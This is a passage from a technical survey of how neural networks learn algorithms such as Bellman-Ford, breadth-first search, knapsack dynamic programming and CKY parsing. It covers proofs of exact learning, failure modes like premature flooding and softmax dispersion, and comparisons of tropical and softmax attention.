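Mohsenvand also looked into why the table-filling tasks lag. For the longest common subsequence, the search tree and the largest sum, he wrote the recurrence into the network by hand and left the rest to be learned. All seven networks he checked were exact on the test problems. When the network had to learn the recurrence from a random start, it scored 97.85%, 74.61% and 45.95% on the three tasks, respectively. The network could represent the right rule, but training didn't find it.

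Mohsenvand found the search-tree recurrence by listing all 219,672 programs in a small language of recurrences and running each on 200 training examples. Six programs fitted, all versions of the same one, and all six were right on every entry of the official test. The search took three seconds. He designed the language knowing the answer, so the result doesn't show that a search could discover an unknown recurrence, but it does show that 200 small examples contained enough information to identify this one.

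### Eight tiny graphs that fix the rule

For Bellman-Ford there is a proof that a good enough fit leads to the right rule. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, begin with a network that has only five parameters, a, b, c, p and q. One layer computes

new x(v) = ReLU(c × m + q), where m is the minimum, over v and its neighbours u, of ReLU(a·x(u) + b·w(u, v) + p).

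Here x(u) is the current distance at u. This layer performs Bellman-Ford if c is positive, ca = 1, cb = 1 and cp + q = 0. Many settings satisfy these conditions, such as a = b = 2, c = 0.5 and p = q = 0.

The training set has eight graphs. Four of them have a single edge from the source, with a different length ℓ in each. The far node starts at "infinity", and after one round its distance should be ℓ. Since the source's distance is 0, the layer outputs cb·ℓ + (cp + q), as long as neither ReLU clips its input. The ReLUs and the minimum can flatten this line at its two ends, but each flat stretch has a single value, so it can match only one of the four targets. At least two of the graphs must therefore lie on the sloping part, and two points determine a line. A perfect fit requires a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so cb = 1 and cp + q = 0.

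The other four graphs have two edges, of lengths ℓ and 0, and one round is already done, so the middle node has distance ℓ. The end node should now get ℓ + 0. The output there is ca·ℓ + (cp + q), so ca = 1 by the same argument. A negative c cannot work, because a would then be negative too, and the end node's huge starting distance would make m zero for every ℓ.

Nerem and colleagues also bound the error when the fit is imperfect. If every output on the eight graphs is within ε/20 of its target, then the layer's output on a graph of any size is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the correct value, plus or minus a further ε. This holds as long as the graph's edge lengths add up to less than the number that represents infinity.

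### The theorem for larger networks

A realistic network has thousands of parameters, and many settings of them could fit a few small graphs, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for every nonzero parameter. Their theorem covers L-layer networks with min pooling, in which every message and update function is an m-layer network. The target is K rounds of Bellman-Ford, where K is at most L.

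The proof counts parameters. A network can carry out K rounds exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero parameters, which is 10 for two rounds, two layers and two-layer functions. The training set contains a few graphs that no network can fit well with fewer. The loss is therefore lowest for a network that uses exactly this many and makes no errors, and any network close enough to the lowest loss must use exactly this many too. With so few non-zero parameters, each round shrinks to a formula with two numbers:

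new x(v) = μ × the minimum, over v and its neighbours u, of (x(u) + ν·w(u, v)).

The remaining training graphs are paths with one or two non-zero edges of different lengths at different positions, and fitting them forces μ and ν close to values that give the right distances. If the loss is within ε of its minimum, every distance the network computes on any graph is within a factor of 1 ± Mε of the true K-round distance, where M is the number of reachable nodes in the training graphs. The theorem also requires ε to be smaller than the penalty for one parameter, which must itself be very small.

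The designer still has to build the minimum into the architecture and use knowledge of Bellman-Ford to choose the training graphs. The theorem assumes a low loss and does not show that training will reach one. Gradient descent cannot use the penalty directly, because a count of non-zero parameters changes only in jumps, so Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the parameters in their experiments instead.

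They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford, using the theorem's graphs and eight more small paths. On 200 test graphs, which included complete graphs with up to 200 nodes, the error relative to the true distances was 0.006 with the penalty and 0.288 without it. They then tested both networks on random graphs in which each node had about five neighbours, running each network once for two rounds and three times in a row for six rounds.

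| Nodes | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, penalty | Two rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0022 | 0.0202 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0029 | 0.0242 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0041 | 0.0183 | 0.0951 |

Graph size had almost no effect on the error, as expected of a rule that uses only a node's neighbours. Running the network three times multiplied the error by three to five without the penalty, but left it about the same with the penalty.

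*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) extends this approach to a broad class of graph algorithms, including other dynamic programs, and identifies some that standard graph neural networks cannot learn. For shortest paths, it replaces the count of non-zero parameters with a smoother penalty that can be minimized directly during training, and the method needs far fewer training graphs.

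### A fixed number of rounds

The theorem guarantees K rounds of Bellman-Ford on a graph of any size, but larger graphs often need more rounds. Even a network that had learned two rounds exactly would find only the best routes of at most two edges. Finding longer routes requires running the network repeatedly, and in practice each run starts from the slightly wrong distances produced by the previous one.

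If each round multiplies the old distance by 1.01 before adding the length of the next edge, the computed distance along a path of n edges of length 1 is (1.01ⁿ − 1) / 0.01.

| Edges | True distance | Computed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.46 |
| 100 | 100 | 170.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 2.1 million |

A 1% error in the edge lengths alone would do much less harm, since the total would be 1% too long at any graph size. Errors compound through the part of the rule that carries old distances forward.

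It can also change which route the rule chooses. Suppose one route has 100 edges of length 1 and another has 60 edges of length 2, so their true lengths are 100 and 120. The faulty rule computes 170.5 for the first and 163.3 for the second, so it chooses the longer route. The error would be easy to miss in a test on ten-edge paths, where it is under 5%.

The penalised network avoided this in Nerem and colleagues' experiment because the scaling in its two layers cancels out. The first layer multiplies everything by some number a, and the second multiplies the old distance by 1/a before adding the next edge. Still, six rounds are a short test, since most pairs of nodes in a random graph with 1,000 nodes and five neighbours per node are only a few edges apart.

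### Networks that fit every hint and still fail

Nerem and colleagues chose their training graphs to determine the rule uniquely, whereas the usual benchmarks draw theirs at random. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi showed in October 2026 what can go wrong with random graphs, using breadth-first search, which amounts to Bellman-Ford without the lengths. In each round, a node becomes "reached" if any of its neighbours already is, and the hint is the set of reached nodes.

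The recurrent network had about 200,000 parameters and was trained on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes, following SALSA-CLRS, a version of the benchmark built for larger and sparser graphs. Training was repeated 23 times with different random starting weights. The test graphs were chains of up to 64 tightly connected groups of 16 nodes each. The largest had 1,024 nodes and took an average of 77 rounds to search.

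Six of the 23 networks failed on the deepest chains, although all six had reproduced every hint on every training graph. They searched correctly at first, then marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got there. One was exact until round 16 and had marked all 1,024 nodes as reached by round 17. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

The failures occurred only on graphs that were both deep and dense. All 23 networks were perfect on mazes that took about 400 rounds, where most squares have two neighbours. Chains of smaller groups, with 4 or 8 nodes each, caused no floods either.

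The cause was that the network received each node's number of neighbours, a common input that breadth-first search doesn't use. Only 1% of training nodes had more than 11 neighbours and none had more than 15, while every node in the test chains had at least 15. A large neighbour count pushed the network's hidden state slightly further toward "reached" in every round. This didn't matter in training, because 99% of the graphs took at most five rounds and the search ended before the drift had a visible effect.

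Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi confirmed this by changing the input while keeping the weights fixed. When they set the neighbour count in one failing network's input to about 13 for every node, the network flooded after 48 rounds. With a count of 15 it flooded after 16 rounds, with 20 after 4, and with 24 after 2. All six failing networks also flooded on mazes when given a false count of 15. Clearing the hidden state every four rounds repaired five of the six. The researchers also tested whether the networks flooded after a fixed number of rounds, and none of the six met the criterion set beforehand.

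The table shows how many of the 23 networks failed on the deep chains after each change.

| Change | Networks that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Give every node the same moderate neighbour count at test time | 0 |
| Train without the neighbour count | 0 |
| Add 200 dense, deeper graphs to the training set | 0 |
| Stop the error signal from crossing between rounds | 0 |
| Start training from random hidden states | 1 |
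| Start the loss at a random round | 5 |
| Let the error signal cross only one round boundary | 7 |

Starting the loss at a random round, which helped the recurrent maze network run for thousands of iterations, barely changed anything here. Stopping the error signal between rounds seemed to eliminate the failures, but the difference between 0 and 6 failures is weak evidence after correcting for the number of comparisons. The three networks of this kind that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi probed also flooded when the neighbour count was high enough.

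Stopping the error signal also did not reliably prevent failure in other designs. The original network averages its neighbours' states. With the neighbour count removed and the averages replaced by sums, which grow with the number of neighbours, 15 of 23 networks failed, and 10 of 23 still failed with the error signal stopped. Some of the failed networks flooded, and others stalled and left nodes unreached. With a different way of updating the hidden state, all 23 failed whether or not the error signal was stopped.

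SALSA-CLRS's own networks take no neighbour count and pool with a maximum, but a few of them flood as well. Among those that searched small graphs correctly, 3 of 7 networks of one type and 1 of 10 of another marked nodes as reached too early on the deep chains. They started doing so at nearly the same round on sparse mazes, so density isn't the trigger, and the cause is unknown. One also flooded on the benchmark's deepest test graphs, starting at round 18. Most of the benchmark's tests end too soon to show this. For example, its random graphs of 800 nodes take only about four rounds to search.

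A penalty on non-zero parameters, like the one in Nerem's theorem, might have removed the dependence on the neighbour count, since using the count requires extra parameters without improving the fit. The study covers only one algorithm, so it is unclear how often other learned steps fail this way.

### Passing only discrete states between steps

Drift and compounding errors can occur only when the hidden state can be slightly wrong. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, prevent this by restricting each node to one of a fixed list of states after every step. In breadth-first search, the list could be "reached" and "not reached". If a step produces 0.97 where 1 is correct, the network rounds it to "reached", and the next step starts from exactly the right state. Only an error large enough to change the selected state has any effect, so small errors cannot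 accumulate.

A finite list also makes it possible to prove that a network is correct on graphs of any size. The next state depends on a limited number of combinations of current states, so the proof only requires checking that the network handles each one correctly. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova got perfect test scores on several algorithms, including when a single network learned all of them.

These networks needed hints to learn the Bellman-Ford step, meaning that during training they received the algorithm's true state at every iteration. Mohsenvand notes that without hints, they label only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs. The discrete-state network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos built for insertion sort also worked only with extra supervision.

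Mohsenvand's own network gets further without hints. In its strictest form, it keeps a set of bits for every pair of items, each recording whether one count is larger than or equal to another. It rebuilds everything else from the original input at each step, so it carries no approximate numbers from one step to the next. Trained only on final answers, it ran depth-first search exactly on every test graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes. It also got every test input right on 9 of the 12 CLRS tasks whose answers depend only on comparisons between numbers.

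He also trained small networks of this type to answer questions such as "is X an ancestor of Y?" from lists of family statements, with a frozen language model reading the sentences. After training on lists of at most 16 statements, they answered every question correctly on lists of 1,000. Of 28 networks trained on this and a similar task, 23 learned their task. A finite check of their weights proved all 23 correct for any number of statements, as long as the statements contain no cycles and the language model reads them correctly.

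Bits are a poor fit for Bellman-Ford because its distances are sums of edge lengths, and no fixed set of comparisons between the original lengths can replace those sums. For the other 18 CLRS tasks, Mohsenvand used a version of the network that carries real numbers from step to step. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova instead keep the numbers separate from the discrete states, so the states control what happens to the numbers but stay exact.

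*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that extremely wide graph neural networks can learn the local rules of graph algorithms exactly from a small set of binary instructions. However, the fixed length of their binary state vectors limits the size of the graphs they can handle. Ten binary entries, for example, can distinguish at most 1,024 nodes.

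## Knapsack and other table-filling problems

In Bellman-Ford, a node updates its distance using its neighbours' distances, and the input graph lists those neighbours. In many other dynamic programs, which fill in a table, a network has to work out from numbers in the input which earlier entries each new entry needs. The knapsack problem is the standard example. Researchers have approached it with a fixed module, a learned step, and a form of attention that uses max-plus arithmetic.

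### Filling in the table

There are n items, each with a value v and a whole-number weight w, and a knapsack that can carry a total weight of at most C. The task is to choose the items that fit and have the highest total value. Let V(i, c) be the best total from the first i items with capacity c. If item i weighs more than c, then V(i, c) = V(i − 1, c). Otherwise

V(i, c) = the larger of V(i − 1, c) and vᵢ + V(i − 1, c − wᵢ).

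The first option skips item i, and the second takes it and uses wᵢ of the capacity. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues use an example with four items and a capacity of 3. One item has a negative value, which can happen when a network supplies the values.

| Items considered | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (value 2, weight 2) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| and B (value 1, weight 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
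| and C (value −1, weight 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| and D (value 3, weight 2) | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The best total is 4, in the bottom right corner. It differs from the entry above it, so D is in the best selection and leaves a capacity of 1. In the column for capacity 1, C changes nothing and B raises the total from 0 to 1, so the best selection is B and D.

With 100 items and a capacity of 275, the table has 27,600 entries to compute, while there are about 10³⁰ possible selections of items. The work grows with the capacity, not with its number of digits, so a capacity of a billion needs a billion columns. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial, and no known method is fast for every knapsack problem.

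A larger knapsack problem can have more items, which adds rows to its table, or more capacity, which adds columns. Either change tends to raise the totals in the table, even if the items come from the same range as in smaller problems. A network trained on small knapsacks therefore has to handle larger numbers in large ones, so size generalisation here also requires some value generalisation.

### The recurrence as a fixed module

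Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues write the recurrence into a network layer and replace its maximum with a smoothed one. With entropy smoothing and γ = 1, the example's total is 4.67 instead of 4. The gradient gives selection probabilities of 0.26 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.003 for C and 0.70 for D.

The layer can also draw whole selections at random. It starts with the last item, takes it with the probability stored for the current capacity, subtracts its weight from the capacity if it was taken, and repeats this with the item before it. An item that no longer fits has a probability of zero, so every selection stays within the capacity. In the example, the layer draws the best selection 51% of the time.

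The same code handles top-k selection, which picks the k highest-scoring items from a list. Every item gets a weight of 1 and the capacity is k. Setting the first row to minus infinity everywhere except at capacity 0 forces the layer to pick exactly k items.

The proof that only entropy makes the order of the items irrelevant uses a knapsack with room for one of three items. The recurrence merges item 1 with the option of taking nothing, then merges in item 2, then item 3. Reversing the list makes it merge the items in the opposite order. When all three values are large, the option of taking nothing drops out, and the two results can always agree only if merging is associative. Mensch and Blondel had already shown that this requires entropy.

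In practice, order may matter less than being able to rule items out. In one experiment, each input was the average of three images of handwritten digits, and the network had to identify which three of the ten digits the input contained and then rebuild the image. The reconstruction error was 0.0023 with the squared norm and 0.0027 with entropy. When the layer drew selections at random during training, the error rose to 0.0038 with entropy but stayed at 0.0023 with the squared norm. Two existing top-k methods did as well as the squared norm, so the result is stronger evidence for sparse selections than for DP.

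In the knapsack experiment, a network predicted the values of the items from a list of features, and the layer received the weights and the capacity, which was half the items' total weight. The network learned from correct selections, using the same loss as for correct paths. On problems with 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, its selections had lower regret than those of networks trained with four other methods, including added noise and the two-run method.

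Each of these sizes had its own data and its own network, with one output per item, so a network trained on 10 items could not handle 100. The experiment therefore measures how well a network learns values through the recurrence and does not test whether the network generalises to other sizes.

Their bound on the smoothing error suggests that larger problems need weaker smoothing. With entropy smoothing, the total error in the selection probabilities is at most n × (number of selections that fit) × exp(−δ/γ), where δ is the difference in value between the best and second-best selections. When the capacity is half the total weight, at least half of all selections fit. If δ is 1, keeping this bound below 0.01 requires γ to be at most about 0.08 with 10 items and 0.013 with 100.

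Yet Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues used γ = 5 at every size, although a typical item was worth only about 4. This did no harm, because the network can make up for strong smoothing by predicting larger values. Multiplying γ by some number has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing all the values by it. They also tested with the exact recurrence, where only the relative sizes of the values affect the final choice.

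In another test, a program ran a simulated shop for 80 time steps, choosing which of 20 products to display within a capacity limit. It earned more than versions trained with added noise or with PPO, and came close to an expert that had access to the customers' hidden preferences.

A programmer wrote the knapsack algorithm into the layer in all of these experiments, so the layer does not learn it. Errors at test time come from the predicted values.

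### Learning to fill in the table

*KNARsack* (Požgaj, Georgiev and colleagues, 2025) trained a graph neural network to fill in the knapsack table itself. The CLRS benchmark leaves knapsack out because generating enough solved examples of such problems is hard, but dynamic programming can supply them if the capacities are modest.

The network has a node for each capacity from 0 to C. At step i, it receives the weight and value of item i. Each node then predicts its entry in row i of the table and whether the best selection at that capacity includes the item. Both are hints, so the correct table is available at every step in training.

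To fill the table correctly, node c has to combine its own total with the total at node c − wᵢ, and wᵢ changes at every step. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) points out that DPs often need a broad range of computations, and looking up an entry at a distance given by the input is one that Bellman-Ford does not need. Požgaj and colleagues label every pair of nodes with the difference between their capacities, and without these labels the predicted tables were blurred. The labels distinguish differences only up to 8, and the network receives each weight as a category from a fixed list, so it cannot handle items heavier than those on the list.

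A second network does the backtracking. It uses the decision table to go through the items, deciding in one step whether to take an item and reducing the remaining capacity in another. Combining the two steps made generalisation worse.

They did three training runs on problems with up to 16 items and a capacity of up to 16, then tested on 64 problems of each size. The baseline network predicted the selection directly from the items, without hints. The table shows how often each system found exactly the right selection.

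| Items | Capacity | Baseline without hints | Ordinary step | Scale-invariant step | Scale-invariant step, exact backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 38.5% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
| 16 | 64 | 25.0% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 57.8% |
| 32 | 32 | 0% | 17.7% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 64 | 16 | 3.1% | 13.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 64 | 64 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Learning the table helps, but at 64 by 64, no system solved any problems in any run. Replacing the second network with an exact backtracking program changed little, so most of the errors are in the table.

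Much of this doesn't show up in the more common score, F1 over individual items. With 16 items and a capacity of 64, the baseline's F1 was 94.3%, higher than the 91.7% of the fully learned system with the scale-invariant step. The baseline's scores were identical in all three runs and about what we would expect from a network that always tries to take everything, since most of the items fit.

### The shortcut through item values

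Backtracking needs only the weights and the decision table. When Požgaj and colleagues also gave the second network the item values, it did worse on larger problems, even with a perfect decision table. They concluded that it was using the values as a shortcut. Valuable, light items are usually in the best selection, so a network can do fairly well on small problems by guessing from the values, without learning to follow the table. These guesses become less reliable when there are more items.

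They suspect that the same shortcut made their first attempt fail, in which a single network did both jobs. Removing the values prevents the shortcut, but the designer has to know which inputs the algorithm doesn't use. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's networks had a similar problem with neighbour counts, which breadth-first search doesn't use either.

### Why a scale-invariant step helped

The ordinary network predicted totals that were too low in the part of the table with the most items and the highest capacity, where the true totals were larger than any in training. In the knapsack recurrence, multiplying every value by 10 multiplies every total by 10 and changes no decision. Požgaj and colleagues built this symmetry into the network by removing constant offsets, layer normalisation and gates, which break it.

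Multiplying all the item values by 10 lowered the ordinary network's F1 score on the decision table from 99.1% to 46.0% on 16-by-16 problems, while the scale-invariant network stayed at 98.9%. On problems with 64 items and a capacity of 16, with the original item values, the scale-invariant network scored 97.2% and the ordinary one 90.9%.

The symmetry does not fully determine the rule. A step that multiplied old totals by 1.01 before adding the next value would also be scale-invariant, but its errors would compound from row to row. Larger problems also bring new ratios that the symmetry doesn't cover, such as an item worth 0.5 added to a total of 15 instead of 4.

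On 64-by-64 problems, the scale-invariant network scored 86.1% on the decision table. Backtracking reads 64 of these decisions in a row. If each had an independent 90% chance of being right, all 64 would be right in about one problem in 850. The network approximates one step of the algorithm well, but the algorithm needs every step in a long series to be exactly right.

The same design did better on subset sum, where the task is to find numbers that add up to a target. After training on at most 16 numbers and targets up to 16, it exactly solved 99.0% of problems with 64 numbers and a target of 16, but only 25.5% with 16 numbers and a target of 64. One possible reason for the drop with larger targets is that the network receives each column's target as a fraction of the largest one, so neighbouring columns are 1/17 apart in training and 1/65 apart in the larger test. Mahdavi and colleagues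 traced failures in CLRS to the same kind of position number.

### Training through the backtracking

When the two networks are trained separately, errors in the final selection are never used to correct the network that fills in the table. Požgaj and colleagues therefore wrote a differentiable version of backtracking, which keeps a probability for every possible remaining capacity. At each item, it uses the decision table to split each of these probabilities between taking and skipping the item. The item's final probability is the sum of the "taking" shares across all capacities.

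Training through this calculation was unstable, with gradients that exploded or vanished. The suggested cause is the long chain of multiplied probabilities, the use of a single number per state, or both. If a path through the table includes 64 decisions with a probability of 0.9 each, its weight is about 0.001, and the correction that reaches the table along that path is correspondingly small.

Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues use essentially the same calculation in their layer's second pass, yet they trained on knapsacks of 100 items without reporting this trouble. The gradient of their knapsack loss is simply the predicted selection minus the correct one, so training does not have to differentiate through the second pass. Their decision probabilities also come from an exact recurrence over 100 values, whereas a learned table has thousands of separately predicted entries that may be inconsistent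 with one another.

### A guarantee for approximation

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* proves that a graph neural network can approximate the correct total for problems including knapsack, at any input size. The proof requires bounds on how fast the network's output and the true answer can change as the input changes. The training set must contain an example close to every possible input, by a suitable measure of distance. The loss adds a penalty if the network's bound exceeds the true answer's.

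If the network's output and the correct output each change by at most 2 per unit of distance, every input is within 0.01 of a training example, and the network's error on the examples is at most 0.01, then its error on any input is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05. The bound holds for arbitrarily large problems because, with the right measure of distance, even a huge problem is close to some small one.

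The guarantee requires a carefully built training set, which may have to be very large, and KNARsack's random examples do not meet this condition. The guarantee also limits only the error in the total value, so a network could meet it and still pick the wrong items when the totals of two selections differ by less than that error.

### Why softmax attention spreads out

Attention has a more basic difficulty with larger problems, which Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If the scores going into softmax always lie within a range of width δ, the weight on any one of n items is at most e^δ/n. As n grows, every weight shrinks toward zero, including the weight on the item that should be selected, an effect they call dispersion.

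On a file of about 4,000 tokens (word pieces), the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model, had an average score range of 5.69. Since e^5.69 is about 296, a head with this range cannot put more than about 7% of its weight on any one of 4,096 items.

A transformer cannot keep its attention sharp by producing ever larger scores on longer inputs. Its vocabulary is finite, so its input vectors lie in a bounded region. Each later layer applies a continuous function or takes a weighted average, so its outputs also stay in a bounded region, whatever the input length. Therefore, for any trained transformer of this kind and any threshold above zero, there is a length beyond which every attention weight in every head falls below that threshold. The theorem does not give that length for a particular model, and a model with a wide range of scores may stay sharp on all the inputs it receives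 in practice.

They also trained a small network with one attention head to find the highest-priority item in a set and report its class, using sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384. Sharpening the softmax when its weights looked too spread out raised accuracy on the two larger sizes to only 57.7% and 14.0%.

### Attention in max-plus arithmetic

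Hashemi and colleagues replace the softmax with a maximum. Their layer, Tropical Attention, first takes the logarithm of its inputs, after setting negative ones to zero, and subtracts a learned constant. It then computes three vectors for each item, called the query, key and value as in ordinary attention, but uses max-plus arithmetic, so each entry is the maximum of several sums. The score between item i's query q and item j's key k is

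score(i, j) = −[the largest entry of (q − k) − the smallest entry of (q − k)].

If q = (3, 5, 1) and k = (1, 3, −1), every difference is 2 and the score is 0, the highest possible. With k = (1, 1, 1), the differences are 2, 4 and 0, so the score is −4. Adding the same number to every entry of q or k has no effect. Each entry of the output for item i is then

output(i) = the maximum, over all items j, of score(i, j) + value(j),

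and an exponential turns the result back into ordinary numbers. No weights have to sum to one, so adding a thousand poor candidates leaves the maximum unchanged.

Hashemi and colleagues prove that such a network can run any max-plus DP on a graph. Each node gets its own attention head. The keys of the node's parents match its query, so their scores are 0, and all other keys are far from it, so their scores are very negative. The value for each parent is its current total plus the score of the edge. The maximum gives the node's next total, as in the recurrence. For a graph with N nodes, T layers of N heads run T steps of the DP.

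The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The network also has to grow with the problem, with one head per node and one layer per step, so the theorem doesn't establish whether a network of fixed size can handle larger inputs. The trained network had one layer and two heads. A knapsack table for 8 items and a capacity of 20 has 168 entries to compute, far more than this network could fill in by the method in the proof.

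Because the layer adds logarithms, it effectively multiplies the original numbers, so edges of length 2 and 3 would naturally give 6 instead of 5. To get 5, an earlier part of the network would have to output e² and e³, and a learned approximation to the exponential is likely to be accurate only over the range of numbers seen in training.

### Where max-plus attention won and where it did not

Hashemi and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 tasks with 8 input items. In the tables below, "longer inputs" means 64 items, or 16 nodes for the graph problems. "Larger values" means 8 items with numbers outside the training range, such as 11 to 21 after training on 1 to 10. "Adaptive" is the sharpened softmax of Veličković and colleagues.

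The first table gives the mean squared error on tasks with a numerical answer, so lower is better.

| Task | Longer: softmax | Longer: adaptive | Longer: tropical | Larger: softmax | Larger: adaptive | Larger: tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 41 | 37 | 24 | 32 | 45 | 23 |
| Fractional knapsack | 125 | 118 | 117 | 394 | 309 | 168 |
| Fewest coins | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
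| Balanced partition | 13.48 | 4.19 | 0.25 | 34.45 | 5.35 | 5.80 |
| Bin packing | 136.50 | 129.82 | 95.36 | 0.56 | 24.81 | 0.20 |
| Floyd-Warshall | 37.57 | 38.09 | 20.08 | 81.44 | 58.17 | 59.41 |

The second gives F1 scores on classification tasks, so higher is better. Quickselect finds the k-th smallest number in a list, and 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers add up to a target.

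| Task | Longer: softmax | Longer: adaptive | Longer: tropical | Larger: softmax | Larger: adaptive | Larger: tropical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset sum | 18% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 38% | 72% |
| Quickselect | 3% | 17% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Convex hull | 45% | 49% | 95% | 21% | 21% | 34% |
| Connected components | 40% | 52% | 71% | 82% | 65% | 85% |
| 3SUM | 81% | 80% | 82% | 28% | 30% | 25% |

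On longer inputs, Tropical Attention had the best result on every task, though the gain was tiny on fractional knapsack and 3SUM. On larger values, it did slightly worse than the adaptive softmax on Floyd-Warshall and balanced partition, and it was the worst of the three models on 3SUM. The logarithm may be part of the reason, since these tasks all depend on adding input numbers, but knapsack and subset sum also depend on addition, and Tropical Attention did best on both.

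A third test randomly altered some of the input numbers. Tropical Attention was best on every task except connected components, where it scored 25% against 31% for the adaptive softmax. These scores are weak evidence of whether a model learned an algorithm, because Hashemi and colleagues computed the correct answers from the unaltered numbers. An exact knapsack program would solve the altered problem, so it would often be marked wrong.

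They also plotted the attention patterns for knapsack. The softmax patterns faded as inputs grew from 8 to 1,024 items, while the tropical pattern stayed sharp, which they read as strong evidence that the network had learned the structure of the problem. But a squared error of 24 on longer inputs means that its totals were typically off by about 5, or half the value of the best item, whereas the exact recurrence would have no error. A sharp pattern shows that the network concentrates on a few items, but they may not be the right ones. On this evidence, tropical attention approximates the algorithm better than softmax attention does, and much better on some tasks, but it did not learn the knapsack algorithm.

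### Errors that a maximum cannot fix

Mohsenvand explains that a sharp maximum may not be enough because it fixes only dispersion. He also identifies an error of resolution, where the learned scores are slightly wrong, and an error that builds up when a network passes inexact numbers from one round to the next.

Mohsenvand trained softmax networks on the highest-priority task, again with at most 16 items. Within each class of item, the score rose with priority, but each class also had its own fixed offset, equal to between 0.2% and 0.6% of the priority range. If priorities are spread evenly, the top two of 16 items are about 6% of the range apart on average, so the offsets hardly matter. Among 4,096 items the gap is about 0.02%, so the network often picks an item because of its class. When he replaced the softmax with an exact maximum at test time, these networks were right on only 36.3%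 of sets of 4,096 items.

To fix this, he compares the priorities directly inside the layer, so that no learned offset can affect the comparison. After training on at most 16 items, this network's error rate stayed at or below 0.05% in all ten training runs at every size tested, up to 16,384 items.

A variant trained with a soft version of the comparisons was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096. When exact comparisons replaced the soft ones at test time, with the same weights, it was right on at least 99.96%. This kind of swap is a useful way to tell a learned algorithm from an approximation. The variant had learned the right rule and lost accuracy through its soft calculations, whereas the softmax networks had learned a slightly wrong rule, so switching to an exact maximum could not fix them.

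Finding the largest item involves no addition, but most DP recurrences add as well as compare. Mohsenvand also trained Bellman-Ford networks on small graphs and tested them on a map of 250 towns. With the sums of road lengths written in by hand, all three networks found the right previous town for every town. Three networks that had to learn the arithmetic and carry real numbers from round to round got 58, 27 and 137 of the 250 right.

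## Parsing algorithms inside question-answering and translation models

Most of the knapsack experiments tested whether a network could handle larger problems. Sentences add another difficulty, because people constantly combine familiar words in new ways. A sentence has a tree structure, in which small phrases combine into larger ones, and chart parsing is a DP that finds the tree. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups built DPs of this kind into neural networks, partly hoping the networks would handle new combinations of known parts.

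### A table with an entry for every span

A span is a run of neighbouring words. The phrase "old men and women" has ten spans, from the four single words up to the whole phrase. The phrase is ambiguous because the women may or may not be old, and each reading has its own parse tree. Suppose a network scores how well each span works as a phrase, giving 2 to "old men", 1 to "and women", 4 to "men and women" and 0 to every other span. The best tree is the one whose spans have the highest total score.

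The CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, who published versions of it in the 1960s, works from short spans to long ones. Number the gaps between words from 0 to 4, and write s(i, j) for the score of the span from gap i to gap j. Let B(i, j) be the best total for any tree over that span. It is 0 for a single word, and otherwise

B(i, j) = s(i, j) + the maximum, over all split points k between i and j, of B(i, k) + B(k, j).

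| Span | Totals for each split | Span's own score | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| old men | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| men and | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| and women | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| old men and | old + men and: 0; old men + and: 2 | 0 | 2 |
| men and women | men + and women: 1; men and + women: 0 | 4 | 5 |
| old men and women | old + men and women: 5; old men + and women: 3; old men and + women: 2 | 0 | 5 |

The best tree groups "men and women" together, so "old" describes both. A method that first joined the highest-scoring pair of neighbours, "old men", could reach a total of at most 3.

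A four-word phrase has 5 possible trees, and a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. For the 20-word sentence, dynamic programming fills a table of 210 entries and compares only 1,330 splits. Each entry combines two earlier answers, so the solution is a tree, whereas the shortest-path recurrences produced a path. RNA folding uses a similar recurrence.

Training data for translation or question answering rarely include parse trees, so the network must infer them. The usual approach is to keep every possible tree, weighted by its probability. With entropy smoothing and γ = 1, the best tree in the example has a probability of 0.64, and "men and women" is a phrase with probability 0.88. Later layers use these probabilities, which lets training adjust the span scores based on errors in the final answer.

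The classical form of this calculation is the inside algorithm, which sums over all trees in the time CKY takes to find the best one. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) uses such a chart, with a vector for each span, to learn a grammar from unannotated sentences. Its results depended on the random starting weights. According to the paper, summing over so many trees gives the training objective many local minima, and gradient descent may settle in any of them.

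### Attention with a parser inside

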